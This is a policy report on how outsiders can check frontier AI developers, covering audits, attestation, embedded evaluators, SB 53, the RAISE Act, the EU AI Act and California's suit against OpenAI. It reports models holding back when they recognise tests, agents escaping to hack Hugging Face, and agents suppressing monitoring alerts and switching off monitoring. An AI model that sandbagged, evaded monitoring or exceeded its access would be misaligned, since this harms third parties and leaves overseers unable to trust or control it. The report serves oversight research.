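In January 2026 the best outside assessments had reached Level 1. Brundage and colleagues thought Level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, Level 3 possibly by early 2027 and Level 4 possibly by late 2027, the last two only with heavy investment. They very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for Level 1, $1 million or more for Level 2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Frontier developers can afford this. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that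 Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing in eleven months. The scarcer resources are skilled people, secure ways of giving them access, and companies willing to be examined.

Any conclusion about a model can go out of date within days, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes.

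### Proving which model took the test

An outsider who reads that a model passed a test may wonder whether the developer tested that model at all. Engineers are developing ways for the developer to prove that it did without revealing the model's weights.

The most practical method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The method has four steps.

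1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, the same kind of short code that exposes changes to a log.
2. The developer loads the encrypted weights into the enclave, and the tester loads the encrypted questions.
3. The chip runs the test and produces a statement containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the test software and the score. It signs this with a key built in by the manufacturer, a process called attestation.
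4. Anyone can verify the signature and compare the hash of the weights with the published one.

In a mutually protected test, the tester never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions, so the developer cannot train its next model on them. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this kind of test on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

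A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics alone to show that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, and reveals nothing else about the weights. These proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a method published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a thousand proofs would take up to 250 hours, and an agent working on a single long task may run its model thousands of times.

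Enclaves are faster but require trust in the hardware. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from supposedly sealed systems. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it owns its data centre. Someone who extracted an attestation key could sign a false test result.

Even a flawless proof covers only one version of the weights. Another day of training changes the hash, and the proof no longer applies. Customers receive answers rather than weights, so they cannot compute the hash themselves. Auditors can compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and released models, but this is weaker evidence. The chip would also sign a misleading score if the questions were too easy, or if the model recognised the test and held back.

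### Evaluators inside the company

Testing the finished model just before release can miss the most serious problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on things a tester cannot learn by questioning the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy in use. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so they may behave differently during them. Apollo has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it has been taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing can be judged separately from that interest.

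Anthropic has begun to keep its September promise to outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person METR team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices. Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings from what it publishes.

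An evaluator embedded in the company has much more access than earlier reviewers had. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft internal review and five passages it had removed from the public version of a risk report, and it answered more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions rest on non-public evidence. But a reviewer who works from documents has to know what to ask for, while an embedded evaluator may hear about a problem that nobody thought to include. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An embedded evaluator might have read those warnings, which questioning the finished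 model would not have revealed.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff.

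The objection about authority is the strongest. A bigger team or a different office would not help if Anthropic could end the arrangement after an embarrassing report. Social ties are harder to avoid while so few people have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical work on an audit without leading it.

Deep access also creates a security risk, because every evaluator who can see a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

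### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to pay an outside examiner comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors, usually too little to cover the measurements.

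Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
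- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

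The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out if they didn't. Emissions fell by 28%, mainly at the dirtiest plants, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The state approved the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random (3ie, 2019).

The old audits gave the public almost no information. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of plants exceeded the limit on airborne particles, but standard audits cited only 7%. Even if all those citations were correct, of every 100 plants, 93 passed and only 41 of those were within the limit. A pass then raised the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41% to 44%.

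### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

AI developers choose their auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did, and an evaluator that wants access to the next model has a similar reason to be lenient. Under a similar reform, developers could pay into a common fund, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, and an independent body could choose the evaluators and set fees high enough to cover proper work. A second team could repeat a sample of each evaluator's tests if the developer kept the exact version of the model. Brundage and colleagues want a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

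Other features would be harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all perform the same measurements, but frontier AI has only a handful of qualified evaluators, and a specialist in biological weapons can't swap places with a specialist in deception. The engineers who checked the auditors' readings could also use instruments to find the right answer. With AI models, two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a bonus for accuracy would need an agreed right answer. If the bonus instead rewarded agreement with a second team, evaluators might learn to give the expected answer.

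The regulator's power to close a plant or cut off its electricity also mattered. It reserved the harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and those plants reduced their pollution the most. An honest report about an AI model currently goes to a company that is free to ignore it. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries, and they tested the four changes together, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Still, Gujarat's rules against cheating had failed for years before the experiment, which gives good reason to doubt that codes of conduct and disclosure of conflicts of interest will be enough while developers choose and pay their examiners.

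### The Boeing 737 MAX

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. These employees answered to Boeing's managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who replied said they felt undue pressure, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 final report on the aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but the FAA staff who set pilot training requirements did not know about the extension and let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual. The software contributed to both of the aircraft's fatal crashes.

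AI developers also change their products after someone has checked them. An evaluator who approved a model in March may know nothing about the tools the company connected to it in April, so the developer has to report changes, and someone independent has to check that it does.

Boeing's case also shows the danger of a regulator not using its powers. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft at any time. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came in March 2019.

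### The American order and accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can look for cybersecurity dangers. The National Security Agency leads the work on classified tests, and a classified process also determines which models are covered. The order bars federal agencies from introducing "pre-release code-audits, licensing, or permitting regimes".

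The Atlantic Council published ten experts' reactions to the order. Kit Conklin thought a voluntary system was better than compulsory clearance because it lets the government understand the risks without slowing American firms in their competition with China. Tess deBlanc-Knowles warned that a developer in a hurry could skip the examination. Raul Brens Jr. asked whether 30 days is long enough, given that the US government took about two months to coordinate its response to Anthropic's Mythos model. Steven Tiell objected that hospitals and local governments would have to act on assessments they could not verify. Nitansha Bansal noted that the effect would depend on what officials do when they find a serious risk, which the order does not specify.

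The government also has its own interests. Jen Roberts expects the tests to give American intelligence agencies an advantage in offensive hacking. An agency that discovers a model can break into computers may therefore have mixed feelings about removing that ability.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu summarised its terms as telling companies to police themselves.

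On 3 December the companies agreed on dates. The deadlines below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what they may see and when they must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
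| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Who judges whether the plan is good enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether outsiders can read the standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the public learns the result |

The last commitment is the weakest because the companies promise only that they "will aim to" hold the meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

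The accord may do some good, because six competitors have accepted that an outsider should check their controls. Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it "a start". But a company that selects and pays its own auditor, with no common standard and no duty to publish, has recreated most of the system that failed in Gujarat. It could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a firm that will not begin work until spring, and release several models before then.

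### Bank supervisors and the power to stop

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is only partly accurate, because bank supervisors can take increasingly severe measures. They begin by asking a question, and if the answer is unsatisfactory, they issue a warning and then an order. Beyond that, they can block a dividend, stop a line of business, force out managers or, as the most severe measure, close the bank. Rosenbacke and colleagues say supervisors use the milder measures a thousand times for every time they close a bank. Bankers take the early question seriously because harsher measures could follow.

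Anthropic's evaluators can investigate and report, which puts them near the bottom of this ladder. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that a company that picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them has something like an internal compliance department (reported by 凤凰网). Companies are already free to set up such departments.

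Hill also acknowledges that bank supervision has failed to prevent major collapses, that supervisors can grow too close to the banks, and that the cost favours big firms over small ones. Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 even though Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, had inspected it 108 times between 2018 and 2022 and listed 382 problems, 113 of which it rated high or critical.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to be able to halt training runs above a stated size, the release of models above a stated level of ability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. A concern would go first to a named executive, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to call a halt would not report to the chief executive. The main argument for this arrangement is that some decisions, such as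 publishing a model's weights, cannot be reversed.

The main argument against it is that evaluators make mistakes. In the invented audit of 1,000 models, 275 models failed and 35 of those were safe. If every failure blocked a release, about one in eight blocked models would be safe, and the public would lose whatever good those models could have done. Evaluators might also become too cautious, since people would blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom for a useful product they delayed.

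An appeal would correct many of the errors, but it would also clear some unsafe models. Suppose an equally good second team, whose mistakes are independent of the first team's, re-examines all 275 failures, and a pass lifts the stop. About 33 of the 35 safe models would be cleared, but so would 48 of the 240 unsafe ones. This may be a reasonable trade for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it later. It looks much worse for published weights, which the developer cannot withdraw, so in that case the first stop should hold until someone explains why the two teams disagreed. The case for stop authority is therefore strongest for the few actions that nobody can undo.

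Critics also ask what entitles a private non-profit to overrule a company. Banking offers a loose precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks agreed to let their clearing house examine members when rumours spread, publish what it found, and suspend or expel those that did not pass. Legislation came later. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that AI developers could likewise begin with a contract giving an outsider the power to stop them.

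A contract would bind only the companies that signed it, and they would negotiate the exceptions. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally because its competitors had made no such promise, and it would have the same reason to let a contract lapse. A contract signed by several rivals would be harder to abandon, but a developer that refused to sign could still release any model it wanted.

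## Laws that compel disclosure and attach penalties

A law also binds developers that would never have signed a contract. It can add three things to voluntary disclosure: a duty to report even when the news is bad, a penalty for false statements, and a public body with a right to see the underlying evidence. The duty to report changes what outsiders can infer from a missing report. They could only guess why xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, but a large developer that released a frontier model in California that way today would be breaking the law.

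### Three laws compared

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

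The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that spells out how to comply. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the Commission another way that it meets the same duties.

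| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only if revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market. The safety duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations |
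| What they file or publish, and when | A safety framework, reviewed yearly, and a report on each new model by the day of release | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Technical documents on request. Under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model, normally before release |
| What the public sees | The framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, plus a list of developers that have filed statements | A summary of the training data, and summaries of the safety documents where needed |
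| Models used only inside the company | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | The same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule | Largely outside the Act, though the Code covers risks during development |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Between 2 and 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
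| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step in training. Both American laws count the operations used in later fine-tuning as well as those in the original training run.

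Both laws penalize only large developers for missing or false documents. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents, but neither law fines it for failing to do so. Because the laws measure size by revenue, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing also counts as small.

The American penalties used to be larger. A California Legislature analysis shows that late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes cuts from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, and its maximum penalty in the EU would be $600 million.

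The laws differ most in who may see the evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of developers' assessments of internal use, but SB 53 gives it no right to demand the full assessments. A developer that redacts a published document must explain why and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later subpoena it. New York's office can write rules that require more reporting. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, have the Commission order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Government testers in Britain and the United States lack the authority to stop a model.

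None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the public who approved a release or whether anyone objected. New York's disclosure statement must name three contacts at the company to receive the regulator's questions, but they need not have had any part in the release decision.

### Companies write the rules that bind them

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use. The law sets no safety standard, so the company chooses the content, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. The company can weaken the framework without anyone's permission, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

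California's SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a good reason to keep the binding document modest. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law, not the older Preparedness Framework. It says the newer document meets "baseline legal requirements", while the older one can go further. Anthropic has also published a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The rule against breaking one's own framework probably doesn't cover promises that appear only in a voluntary policy. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that lied about keeping such a promise could still violate the law.

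The framework must also explain how the company decides when it has changed a model enough that it must publish a new report. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with only the Thinking version's system card, so whether it had to publish a separate report for Pro depended partly on a test the company had written itself.

The first prominent accusation of a breach concerned this kind of ambiguity. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment that its own framework required for a model so good at hacking. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous, said it had meant the protections for models that could also act alone for long periods, and was confident it had complied. No penalty appears to have followed. A court could decide what the wording meant, but only the attorney general can bring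 such a case.

### The break-in that nobody had to report

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gets access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

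A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, but nobody was hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the incident met the reporting threshold in that law, SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the gap on the governor's veto of his tougher bill two years earlier. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and those did not trigger the law either,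 according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for behavior that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

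The fourth category of incident is the hardest to apply. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents had done this deceptively, the company would have had to decide whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the public will get an annual summary that combines the details and omits the companies' names.

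### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes claims under the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which applies to businesses generally. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53.

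According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes a two-and-a-half-day attack by about 700 agents. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

Bonta's office had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint alleges that the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, and has told the affected organisations. It also says it is being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory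 has found. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident for each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for one breach of SB 53. Courts can also count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements. The other remedies Bonta wants are a greater threat to OpenAI. They include an order to change its practices and the surrender of any profits from them.

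Outsiders learned of the larger number only because investigators had asked for it, which shows the value of a body that can ask questions. The case also shows that a subpoena may produce little when a company resists, which is a good argument for giving a regulator routine access before anything goes wrong.

### Legal deadlines and voluntary ones

California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline can start earlier, as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The difference could have mattered in OpenAI's case if the law had covered the incident. OpenAI could argue under California's wording that it didn't discover the incident until its July audit, while a New York regulator could ask whether the traffic OpenAI's engineers saw in May was enough to support a reasonable belief.

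The EU Code sets reporting deadlines according to the type of harm. A signatory must send a first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved. The five-day category includes cyberattacks, so the Hugging Face break-in fits it much better than it fits anything in SB 53. However, it is unclear how far the duty extends to a model still in testing.

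OpenAI's commitments of September 2026 cover some incidents that California's SB 53 leaves out. The company promised to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident, and it has since created a framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour. These commitments do not depend on deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and the findings go to the public instead of a confidential file. Outsiders would learn more about an incident like the one at Hugging Face under these commitments than under SB 53.

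However, OpenAI decides which incidents are serious, and it can extend its own deadlines. It could remove much of this doubt by writing its disclosure deadlines into the framework it publishes under SB 53. Missing a deadline would then be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. OpenAI could still remove the deadlines later, but it would have to publish its reasons.

### What staff can tell a regulator

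A company chooses what to put in its filings, but an employee may know that a bad test result was left out, that a manager overruled an objection, or that a colleague classed an incident as minor to avoid reporting it. Someone who had seen OpenAI's internal list of incidents could have told the attorney general how many it contained.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for disclosing information, or use a contract to prevent them from disclosing it, if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the employer has broken the Act. The second ground is easier to meet, because an employee who knows that a published safety claim is false does not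 have to show that the public is in danger.

Covered employees are protected if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not if they go to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

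If the company retaliates, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can block a dismissal while the case continues, and a successful employee can recover legal fees.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. One excluded contractors, who do a good deal of the testing at AI companies. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, would probably have qualified while he worked there. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of model training at Anthropic, might not have, although what he saw alarmed him enough to resign. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees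 who report a breach of SB 53, but it was not designed for catastrophic risks.

New York's amended act has no section on reports by staff, so these fall under the state's general employment law. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act. Those rules protect employees, contractors and, in limited circumstances, people who go to the press.

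Staff reports can be weak evidence because an employee may have a grudge or know only part of the story, and the regulator needs enough expertise to recognize when this is so. But if a report names a document or a meeting, an investigator knows what to ask for, which makes it harder for a company to answer a subpoena with blog posts.

### New York City's hiring law

The frontier laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but New York City's Local Law 144, an older and narrower law, offers some evidence. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must tell candidates about the tool, get an independent audit of it for race and sex bias every year, and post a summary of the results online.

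The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Ratios below 0.8 are a common warning sign in American discrimination cases.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the total, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 18 employers used such tools, but 9% if 200 did. Outsiders could not tell which was closer to the truth, a condition Wright and colleagues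 called "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have avoided publishing it by deciding that the law did not apply or by dropping the tool. The possibility of unpublished bad results makes the published ones weaker evidence of fairness, as with the hypothetical developer that could hire three auditors and publish only a pass.

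The city did little to detect violations. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

The frontier laws avoid part of this problem because frontier developers are few and well known, and a count of training operations is less open to interpretation than the phrase "substantially assist". New York State will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone will be able to see whether a well-known developer is missing and ask why. Developing or operating a frontier model there without filing a statement will carry a penalty of $1,000 a day.

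Incident reports are much more like the hiring law. If California's first annual summary contains no incidents, either there were none or the companies decided that theirs did not qualify. Under the present definition, the summary could be empty without anyone breaking the law, even for a year in which one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

### Outside checks on what companies file

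A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits by outside firms from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law requires only that a large developer describe how it uses outside assessors and report how far they were involved with each model, so a developer can comply by reporting that they were not involved. New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement before passing their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU Code goes further by making outside evaluation the norm for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

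California returned to the idea in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

### Three proposals to let Washington block a model

Three major proposals on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

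Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict of these measures. It would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have less to cite when a developer disputed their judgement.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator were still undecided on launch day, the developer would have to wait, whereas under a law that only let the regulator block releases, the developer could go ahead. Requiring approval is a strong protection where a developer plans to publish the weights, but a slow or understaffed regulator would also hold up harmless models.

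The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would give the government the widest powers. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, during which developers could release several generations of models.

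The evaluators inside the companies are the provision most relevant to the Hugging Face incident, which happened before any release.

None of the proposals is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. For now, the only federal arrangement is the voluntary White House accord.

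### Cost, large firms and rules made too early

Compliance takes money that a company could spend on research, and much of the cost is fixed regardless of the company's size. If paperwork, lawyers and monitoring cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million but 0.025% for one that takes in $20 billion. Large firms can therefore tolerate rules that burden their smaller rivals, and may even welcome them. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 raises this suspicion because the company was already building the kind of monitoring it wanted the law to require.

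The American laws address this objection by exempting companies below the revenue threshold from the expensive duties. They also let developers put the required information in a system card, which most developers already publish. OpenAI uses one document for both California and the EU. A company just above the threshold still bears a burden, but it has already paid for a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, which costs far more than the paperwork.

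Different rules in different places add to the cost. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's version "another unique state standard", despite the effort to match California's. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul objected in December 2025 that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments were meant to fix this. New York will also charge large developers the cost of running its new office. A single federal law would be cheaper to follow, but a weak one that overrode state laws could leave the public with less information than it has now.

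The more serious objection is that nobody yet knows which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench useless rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The report defends SB 53 as a way out because a disclosure law produces the evidence that later laws will need. Although one of its contributors now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, the report is also critical of the law, arguing that California has to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

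Supporters of disclosure can also point out that a reporting duty is easier to undo than most regulation. If the reports prove useless, the state can stop asking for them, and the companies have lost some staff time. A licensing system that wrongly blocks models harms the public much more, so the objection about acting too early is stronger against the MONITOR Act than against SB 53.

California set its reporting threshold high to avoid burdening companies with trivial reports, but seven months after the law took effect, the threshold excluded the kind of incident that legislators had worried about. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend updates. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

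## How people affected can obtain reasons and challenge a decision

The filings that California and New York require are of little use to someone who wants to know why a system turned her down. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused to give a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her too great a risk. The customer, called CK in court papers, asked how the credit agency had reached its rating. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law by not telling her. She was still trying to enforce that judgment when the EU's highest court ruled on her case in February 2025.

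A challenge like hers has five steps.

| Step | What the organisation has to do | Where it often breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the person, along with the decision, that an automated system was involved | The only notice is in a privacy policy that she accepted long before |
| Reasons | Tell her which facts about her counted and what would have changed the result | The letter describes the system in general and leaves out her case |
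| Access to the record | Keep the inputs, the version of the system and any changes staff made, and let her or a reviewer see them | A supplier holds the record, or the organisation has deleted it or calls it a trade secret |
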